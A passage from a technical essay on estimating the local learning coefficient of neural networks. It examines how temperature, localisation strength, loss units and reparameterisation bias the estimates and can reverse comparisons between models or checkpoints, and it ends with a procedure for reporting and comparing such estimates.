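The regression works well for w₁²w₂², where the logarithmic correction is the only source of change. It reduces the error to 0.017, from 0.074 at the largest t. The remaining error comes from the constant 1.96, which the straight-line fit omits. This error shrinks roughly as 1/(log t)², so the intercept approaches 0.5 as the temperatures move to larger t.

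With c = 0.01, the crossover is at t ≈ 10⁸ and all five temperatures are on the coarse side of it. The intercept is close to 1/4, about half the true limit. Every point lies within about 0.001 of the line, and the small slope suggests m = 1, which is the correct multiplicity for a pure quartic. **A good fit therefore doesn't show that the intercept is the limit.**

With c = 0.1, the crossover is in the middle of the range, at t ≈ 10,000. The regression fits the rise from 1/4 to 1/2 as a logarithmic correction and overshoots to 0.675, which is impossible because the coefficient of a one-parameter model can't exceed 1/2. In a large network, the same error could produce a plausible number. For the quadratic loss with 10,000 curvatures i^(−2) and γ = 1, the values at t = 10,000 and t = 1,000,000 were 78 and 735. A line through them has an intercept of about 2,050, but the limit is 5,000.

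### What a plateau can't rule out

If the sampler is accurate, agreement between estimates at many temperatures shows that the coefficient is stable over the scales they cover, but a crossover could still occur at a smaller ε. For example, the loss w⁴ has a limiting coefficient of 1/4, and adding 10⁻⁶w² raises it to 1/2. Up to t = 100,000, however, the thermal coefficients of the two losses differ by at most about 0.00005. At t = 100,000, it would take nearly 90 million independent samples just to make the standard error as small as that difference.

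The data in this temperature range are consistent with different limits, so measuring at more temperatures within it or fitting a more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem. Choosing between the limits requires information about the loss that doesn't come from the estimates.

An exact algebraic value is the most direct kind of information. Cullen and colleagues derive one for networks with one hidden layer and a squared activation. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, it is

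λ = K(3p − 1)/2

if the solution is generic and K is not too large. Their theorem describes an idealised solution, and they warn that a trained network may have a lower coefficient.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896. An estimate of that size at nβ = 30 would require a mean excess loss of about 2,700, but a network that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 1 per example. So we shouldn't expect estimates at this setting to match the formula. Cullen and colleagues instead test whether the estimates grow linearly with p and K, and interpret the absolute values only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

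### Bounds from the Hessian

The rank of the Hessian bounds λ even without an exact formula. If the Hessian of the population loss at w* has r positive eigenvalues and d − r zero eigenvalues, a smooth change of coordinates turns K near w* into a sum of r squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other d − r coordinates. Since the two parts share no coordinates, their coefficients add. The squares contribute r/2 and the remainder contributes at least zero, so λ ≥ r/2.

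The remainder also can't contribute more than (d − r)/4. It has no quadratic terms, and a leading cubic term would make it negative on one side of the minimum. It therefore rises no faster than a constant times the fourth power of the distance, and a fourth power in d − r dimensions has coefficient (d − r)/4. Together these give

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4

For c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.01, the curvature at the minimum is 0.0002, which is small but positive, so r = d = 1 and both bounds equal 1/2. Computing one second derivative therefore shows that λ = 1/2, which sampling up to t = 100,000 could not establish. For w₁²w₂² at the crossing, r = 0 and d = 2, so the bounds only place λ between 0 and 1/2.

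The lower bound is easier to use. If r eigenvalues are known to be positive, λ is at least r/2 whatever the others are, so an estimate below r/2 is below the limit because of the scale, the pull or the sampler. The upper bound requires some eigenvalues to be exactly zero, and a numerical calculation can't distinguish zero from 10⁻²⁰. But an exact symmetry can show that they are zero. If it makes s independent directions flat, λ is at most (d − s)/2.

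Cullen and colleagues prove that λ equals the lower bound r/2 for a network's linear approximation around its initial weights. Directions with zero curvature are exactly flat in this approximation, because it removes the quartic and higher terms that could add to λ in the original network.

All of these bounds require the Hessian of the population loss, because the Hessian of the sample loss can have a much lower rank when there are fewer examples than parameters.

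### The cost of a larger nβ

Increasing nβ reduces the error that the regression is meant to remove, but only slowly. Halving the logarithmic correction requires squaring nβ, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. According to Cullen and colleagues, a larger nβ gives a more local estimate with less bias, but the sampler moves less and the estimate becomes noisier.

If the step size is scaled as 1/t for stability, the number of steps needed for directions at the threshold γ/t is proportional to t. Raising t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 to halve the correction could therefore require a thousand times as many steps.

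The estimator also multiplies any error in the mean loss by t. Suppose the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, and a run averages the loss over 5,000 independent batches of 500 examples. At t = 8,690, batch noise adds an error of about 5.5 to λ̂. At t = 1,000,000, it adds about 630, which is more than half the size of a coefficient of 1,000. Computing the loss at w* on the same batches cancels much of this noise.

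Regression increases the noise because it extrapolates to zero, far outside the fitted range of 1/log(nβ). With five equally noisy estimates between nβ = 1,000 and nβ = 100,000, the ratio of the intercept's standard error to that of a single estimate is 2.5. If the range is only 10,000 to 100,000, the ratio is 5.7. Including smaller values of nβ makes the intercept more precise, but a crossover is more likely to separate those values from the limit.

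The amount of data also limits how large t can be, because raising β towards 1 makes the samples fit noise in the training data. For c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.01, the crossover is at t ≈ 10⁸, and reaching it would take about a hundred million examples even at β = 1.

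## When can estimates from two models or checkpoints be compared?

Most studies draw conclusions by comparing estimates, either from checkpoints of one training run or from different networks. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) argues that for this purpose λ̂ mainly has to rank models in the same order as λ, and can be biased. An error that affects every model equally would not change the order. But the gap between an estimate and its limit depends on the shape of each model's loss, so it can differ between models and reverse their order.

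### Two models that change places

Consider two models with purely quadratic losses. Model A has 100 directions of curvature 1, and model B has 400 directions of curvature 0.0001. All their other directions are flat, so the limits are 50 for A and 200 for B. With γ = 1 and a perfect sampler, the formula for many quadratic directions gives:

| t | λ(t) of A | λ(t) of B | Mean excess loss of A | Mean excess loss of B |
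|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 2.0 | 0.495 | 0.0198 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 18.2 | 0.0500 | 0.0182 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 100,000 | 50.0 | 182 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 |

A's estimate is 25 times B's at t = 100 but half of B's at t = 10,000, and the curves cross near t = 3,300. Someone who measured both models at t = 100 would get the limiting order backwards, and repeating the runs at that t would give the same wrong order.

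### Equal t and equal tolerance

Each estimate reflects excess losses near λ̂/(nβ), so two estimates made at the same nβ reflect the same excess losses only if the estimates are equal. At t = 10,000, A's estimate reflects excess losses near 0.005, and B's reflects excess losses near 0.010.

Comparing the models at the same tolerance requires a different temperature for each. For a tolerance of 0.005, A needs t = 10,000 and B needs t = 30,000. B's coefficient is then 150, which is three times A's. The ratio was two at equal t, and its limiting value is four.

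The order of the two estimates is more robust than their ratio. At t = 10,000, B has the higher estimate and therefore the higher mean excess loss. Mean excess loss always falls as t rises, so for any tolerance between the two losses, such as 0.007, A reaches it at a t below 10,000 and B at a t above 10,000. The coefficient at a given tolerance is the tolerance times the t at which the model reaches it, so B's is still higher (130 against 50). The order at one t therefore holds at every tolerance between the two models' mean excess losses at that t, provided that both models have the same γ and the same units of loss, but it may not hold outside that interval.

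Some tolerances are also unreachable. With γ = 1, B's mean excess loss can't exceed 0.02 at any temperature, because the pull keeps the samples close to w* even at t = 0. The two models therefore can't be compared at A's excess loss of 0.495. Weakening the pull to γ = 0.01 would raise B's maximum to 2.

### Settings that change the scale unnoticed

Under the usual choice β = 1/log n, t depends on dataset size. A thousand examples give t = 145 and a hundred thousand give t = 8,690. With the same loss, model B would get an estimate of 2.9 from the smaller dataset and 93 from the larger one. A study of how complexity grows with training data could measure this increase even if the networks were identical.

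For language models, t also depends on how tokens are handled. The theory assumes independent examples, so the loss of a text sequence is the sum of its token losses. Most training code averages them instead. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, replacing the average with the sum at the same nominal nβ effectively multiplies t by 1,024. Counting tokens instead of sequences in n has almost as large an effect. With 100,000 such sequences and β = 1/log n, it raises t from 8,690 to about 5.6 million.

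Any constant factor in the loss has the same effect. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Barajas-Solano (2026) trained networks to satisfy the heat equation by minimizing the mean squared residual, where the residual is the amount by which the network's output fails the equation. To get a likelihood, he treated the residuals as Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which divides the squared residual by 2σ². With σ = 1, the estimated learning coefficient was about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed he tried, although each network had 20,601 parameters. He concluded that all these runs had reached the same very flat region.

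He used 256 points and β = 1/log n, so t was 46, and an estimate of 9.5 implies a mean excess loss of 0.21, or 0.41 in units of the training loss. One of the trained networks had a loss of 0.0000185, so the sampled networks' average loss was about 22,000 times higher. They still solved the equation roughly, since a network that outputs zero everywhere would have a loss of about 20. The runs therefore agree for rough solutions, but this agreement may not extend to the accuracy that training achieved.

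Barajas-Solano also tried other values of σ. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies t by 100 but made the estimates only slightly larger, so the coefficient seems fairly stable over that range. At σ = 0.01, the estimates were often negative. An estimate of 9.5 at that σ would correspond to a mean excess loss of about 0.00004, which is close to the trained network's remaining loss, so nearby weights with slightly lower loss could affect the result. At σ = 1, the remaining loss was far too small to affect the estimates in this way.

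The localisation strength γ is the hardest setting to match because the same value lets small weights move more, relative to their size, than large ones. In a flat direction, the samples have a standard deviation of 1/√γ, so γ = 100 gives 0.1, which is five times the size of a typical weight of 0.02. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report this problem for the language model Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Under standard localisation, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the localisation.

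Some papers write the pull toward w* as γ‖w − w*‖² and others as (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², so two studies that both use γ = 1 may apply pulls that differ by a factor of two. Some papers instead report a radius equal to 1/√γ.

### What a rise between checkpoints means

Suppose model B is a checkpoint, and further training raises the curvature of its 400 directions from 0.0001 to 0.001. The limit stays at 200, but the estimate at t = 1,000 rises from 18 to 100.

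This rise isn't an artefact. With the same pull and temperature, the mean excess loss increases from 0.018 to 0.1, so the loss really has become more sensitive to changes in the weights. But the number of directions that affect the loss is the same as before. An increase in that number could produce the same rise. If the curvatures stayed at 0.0001 and the number of directions grew from 400 to 2,200, the estimate at t = 1,000 would also be 100:

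| t | Before | Curvatures ten times higher | 2,200 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 18 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 182 | 550 |
| Limit | 200 | 200 | 1,100 |

A temperature sweep can distinguish the two explanations. Multiplying every curvature by ten shifts the curve to values of t ten times lower without changing its height. Adding directions of the same curvature multiplies the curve by the same factor at every t. Real training probably does some of both, and a sweep that stops before the curves level off isn't enough to determine how much of each.

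The timing of a rise also depends on t. B's estimate reaches half of the limit when the curvature equals γ/t. If B's curvatures double every 1,000 training steps, raising t tenfold makes this happen about 3,300 steps earlier. The step at which a network appears to enter a new stage therefore depends partly on the estimator, although a sudden change in the loss would appear at nearly the same step over a wide range of t.

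At checkpoints that aren't at a minimum, the gradient also affects the estimates. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) considers a linear loss with gradient g. The usual estimate is then −t²g²/γ, and the learning capacity, which uses the variance of the loss, is +t²g²/γ. With t = 1,000 and γ = 100, if the gradient falls from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, the estimate rises from −100 to −1 while the learning capacity falls from 100 to 1. This loss has no curvature, so both changes come entirely from the gradient. Barajas-Solano likewise warns that low estimates early in training may only mean that the network had not reached a minimum.

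The behavioural loss avoids this problem. Furman and Lau used it when tracking deep linear networks through training, and Ji and colleagues used the version based on KL divergence.

### Changes of coordinates

Unlike the limit, finite-scale values can change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. This matters for comparisons because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

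A linear change of coordinates multiplies every volume by the same constant. The constant disappears from the slope, so λ(ε) doesn't change at any ε unless the pull or the edge of the region affects the estimate. A nonlinear change multiplies the volume element by a factor that varies from place to place. If the largest factor is R times the smallest, the average of λ(ε) between ε/e and ε changes by at most log R. This bound is small when there are only a few parameters. But if each of 1,000 parameters has its own factor that varies by 10%, then R is 1.1^1000 and log R is about 95. The bound is then useful only at tolerances small enough that the overall factor is almost constant over the low-loss region.

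Cullen and colleagues prove a more general invariance result for the limiting exponent. Their map may merge many parameter settings into one, as long as its matrix of first derivatives has full rank. The merged settings add a smooth positive weight to the volume. This weight can't change the limiting exponent, but at a finite tolerance it can vary across the region and change the slope.

The pull breaks the invariance even for linear changes, because it depends on distance in the original weights. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks is a simple example. Suppose two adjacent layers each have 100 quadratic directions of curvature 0.01, with t = 10,000 and γ = 1, so the estimate is 99. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 100 and multiplying the second layer's weights by 100 leaves the function and the limit of 100 unchanged. But the curvatures become 100 and 0.000001, and the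 estimate falls to 50.5 because the pull now suppresses almost all of the second layer's contribution.

Furman and Lau tested this symmetry because earlier flatness measures based on the Hessian had failed to respect it. They took small ReLU networks, rescaled two adjacent layers by a factor α, and varied α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant up to sampling error. To achieve this, they set a separate step size for each layer by hand, in proportion to the square of its rescaling. A single step size would have been unstable in one layer or far too small in the other. (The paper prints the two layers' factors the wrong way round relative to its own definition of α.)

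The test shows that a sampler can respect the symmetry if someone who knows α adjusts the step sizes. Furman and Lau note that in practice the sampler would have to learn the adjustment. Changing the step sizes also doesn't remove the effect of the pull, because it changes how fast the samples spread but not where they end up. The estimates can therefore stay constant over such a wide range only if the pull is negligible or changes with α. The test covers only rescaling, and Furman and Lau did not check whether the estimator respects other transformations that leave λ unchanged.

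Ji and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. If all of a layer's weights shrink by a factor of 100, the unit of distance shrinks by the same factor, and the pull has the same effect as before. This corrects for rescaling whole layers but not individual hidden units.

Networks with different architectures may have no smooth, invertible map between them, so even the limits of their estimates can differ when they compute the same function. Furman and Lau construct a model that has one parameter, w, and outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. The coefficient therefore measures complexity relative to an architecture, and a lower value in a different architecture doesn't necessarily mean that the network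 has learned a simpler function.

### How published studies fix the scale

Cullen and colleagues keep nβ = 30 and γ = 5 in all their runs on modular addition and compare the resulting estimates. In their main experiment, averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated learning coefficient rises to a peak and then falls as accuracy on held-out data improves, while accuracy on the training data hardly changes.

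Estimates at a fixed scale are enough to support the finding that the loss at that temperature is flatter around the later weights than around the earlier ones, and that the change coincides with generalisation. More evidence is needed to claim that the later solution has a lower learning coefficient in the limit, or that it has more posterior weight, which also depends on its volume.

They also compare the estimate with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures. The two move together until the end of grokking. Then the trace rises while the estimate continues to fall. Cullen and colleagues take this as a sign that curvature alone is an incomplete measure of singular complexity. But a purely quadratic loss can produce the same divergence at their settings:

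| | Trace | Estimate at nβ = 30, γ = 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 directions of curvature 0.1 | 100 | 188 | 500 |
| 100 of curvature 2, 900 of curvature 0.001 | 201 | 49 | 500 |

Each direction adds at most 1/2 to the estimate, however sharp it is, but its contribution to the trace is unbounded. Concentrating the curvature in fewer directions can therefore raise the trace while lowering the estimate. Estimates at higher nβ would help show whether the remaining directions have become exactly flat or only nearly flat.

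Furman and Lau used the same step size, pull strength (γ = 1) and number of sampling steps (100) at every checkpoint in their experiment on deep linear networks. The networks learn linear maps of increasing rank, and the estimate rose each time the rank did. The chains were so short that they acted like a pull of strength 10,000, so the size of each rise in the estimate depends on the curvature of the new directions as well as their number. The conclusion that the estimate detects increases in rank doesn't depend on the size of the rises.

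*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a later version of the transformer study by Hoogland and colleagues, also relies mainly on timing. It tracks the estimate alongside measures of the network's structure and behaviour, and calls the results preliminary evidence of a link between degeneracy and development. Such a link can hold at one scale but not another, so repeating the analysis at other temperatures would show how general it is.

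In reinforcement learning, the loss can also change between experiments. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy would. Changing the training settings changes the regret function but not its set of global minima. The paper therefore uses one fixed loss function to estimate the coefficient for all the agents. This is sensible even when the minima coincide. For example, w² and 100w² have the same minimum and the same limit, but with a pull their estimates agree only if t differs by a factor of 100.

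Cai's study is one of the few that vary the localisation, γ. He followed five small networks as they trained on images of handwritten digits and estimated the learning capacity at four values of γ. He evaluated each sampled point on several independent batches, estimated the batch noise from the spread of the results, and subtracted it. In 19 of the 20 combinations of network and γ, the learning capacity dropped early in training and rose later. At his main setting, the uncorrected values fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks, while the corrected ones rebounded from their mid-training low. Batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40.

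The pattern is thus unlikely to depend on one choice of γ. It could still come partly from changing gradients, which also contribute to the variance. The noise correction removes the error from evaluating the loss on batches, but not any error in the sampler's path.

Ji and colleagues come closest to comparing whole curves. Using a bracket-matching task, they computed the Fisher information matrix for each of Pythia-1B's 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers) at 154 checkpoints. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the quadratic part of λ(t) at every temperature without sampling. At small t this part is proportional to the trace of the matrix, and at large t it measures the number of constrained directions. They compared the trace and the number of constrained directions with how much the model's predictions changed when they removed the component.

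The two ends of the curve gave different results. Changes in the trace followed changes in a component's effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, but mostly through a trend shared across the model. The count was more specific to individual components, and followed changes in effect across components in general, but not the continued growth of a component already in the bracket-matching circuit. A study at a single temperature would have found only one of these relationships, or a mixture of them.

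### A procedure for comparing estimates

These steps avoid the reversals above or at least reveal them:

1. Fix the units of the loss. State whether it is a sum or an average over tokens, whether n counts sequences or tokens, and which constant factors it includes. Use the same loss function and data for every model. If the checkpoints aren't at minima, use the behavioural loss on a common set of inputs.

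2. Report nβ, γ and λ̂/(nβ) with every estimate, along with the step size and chain length. The ratio λ̂/(nβ) lets readers judge whether the sampled networks still do the task. Give the typical size of the weights too, since γ is hard to interpret without it.

3. Sweep the temperature over at least a factor of 100, with chains long enough that more steps don't change the result. Then repeat part of the sweep with γ raised in proportion to nβ. In a quadratic loss only the ratio of t to γ matters, so model B gives 18.2 both at t = 1,000 with γ = 1 and at t = 100,000 with γ = 100. If the estimate changes in this second sweep and the sampler is accurate, the loss isn't quadratic at that scale.

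4. Plot λ̂ against nβ to compare the models at matched t, and against λ̂/(nβ) to compare them at matched ε. The first plot shows where the order changes, and the second gives the size of the difference at a common tolerance. If the plots disagree about the order where their ranges overlap, suspect the sampler or a mismatch in units.

5. Choose the tolerance before looking at the order. If the variation between seeds sets it, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, a natural measure is the typical KL divergence between two seeds' predictions. This can be much larger than the difference in their average losses, because two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

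6. Claim an order only over the range where it holds throughout, and only if the difference exceeds the variation between chains and between seeds.

The tolerance in the fifth step may be hard to reach. If the seeds differ by 0.01 and the estimate at that tolerance is about 1,000, the comparison needs nβ = 100,000, which takes about 1.4 million examples at β = 1/log n. With less data, a researcher can compare the networks at a coarser tolerance and say so, but can't assume that they would rank in the same order at 0.01.

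For models A and B, a sweep from t = 10 to t = 1,000 with γ = 1 would support the claim that A has the higher coefficient over that range. Extending the sweep to t = 10,000 would reveal the crossover at t ≈ 3,300, with A higher below it and B higher above it. Even the longer sweep would not establish which model has the higher limiting coefficient, since the curves could cross again beyond t = 10,000.
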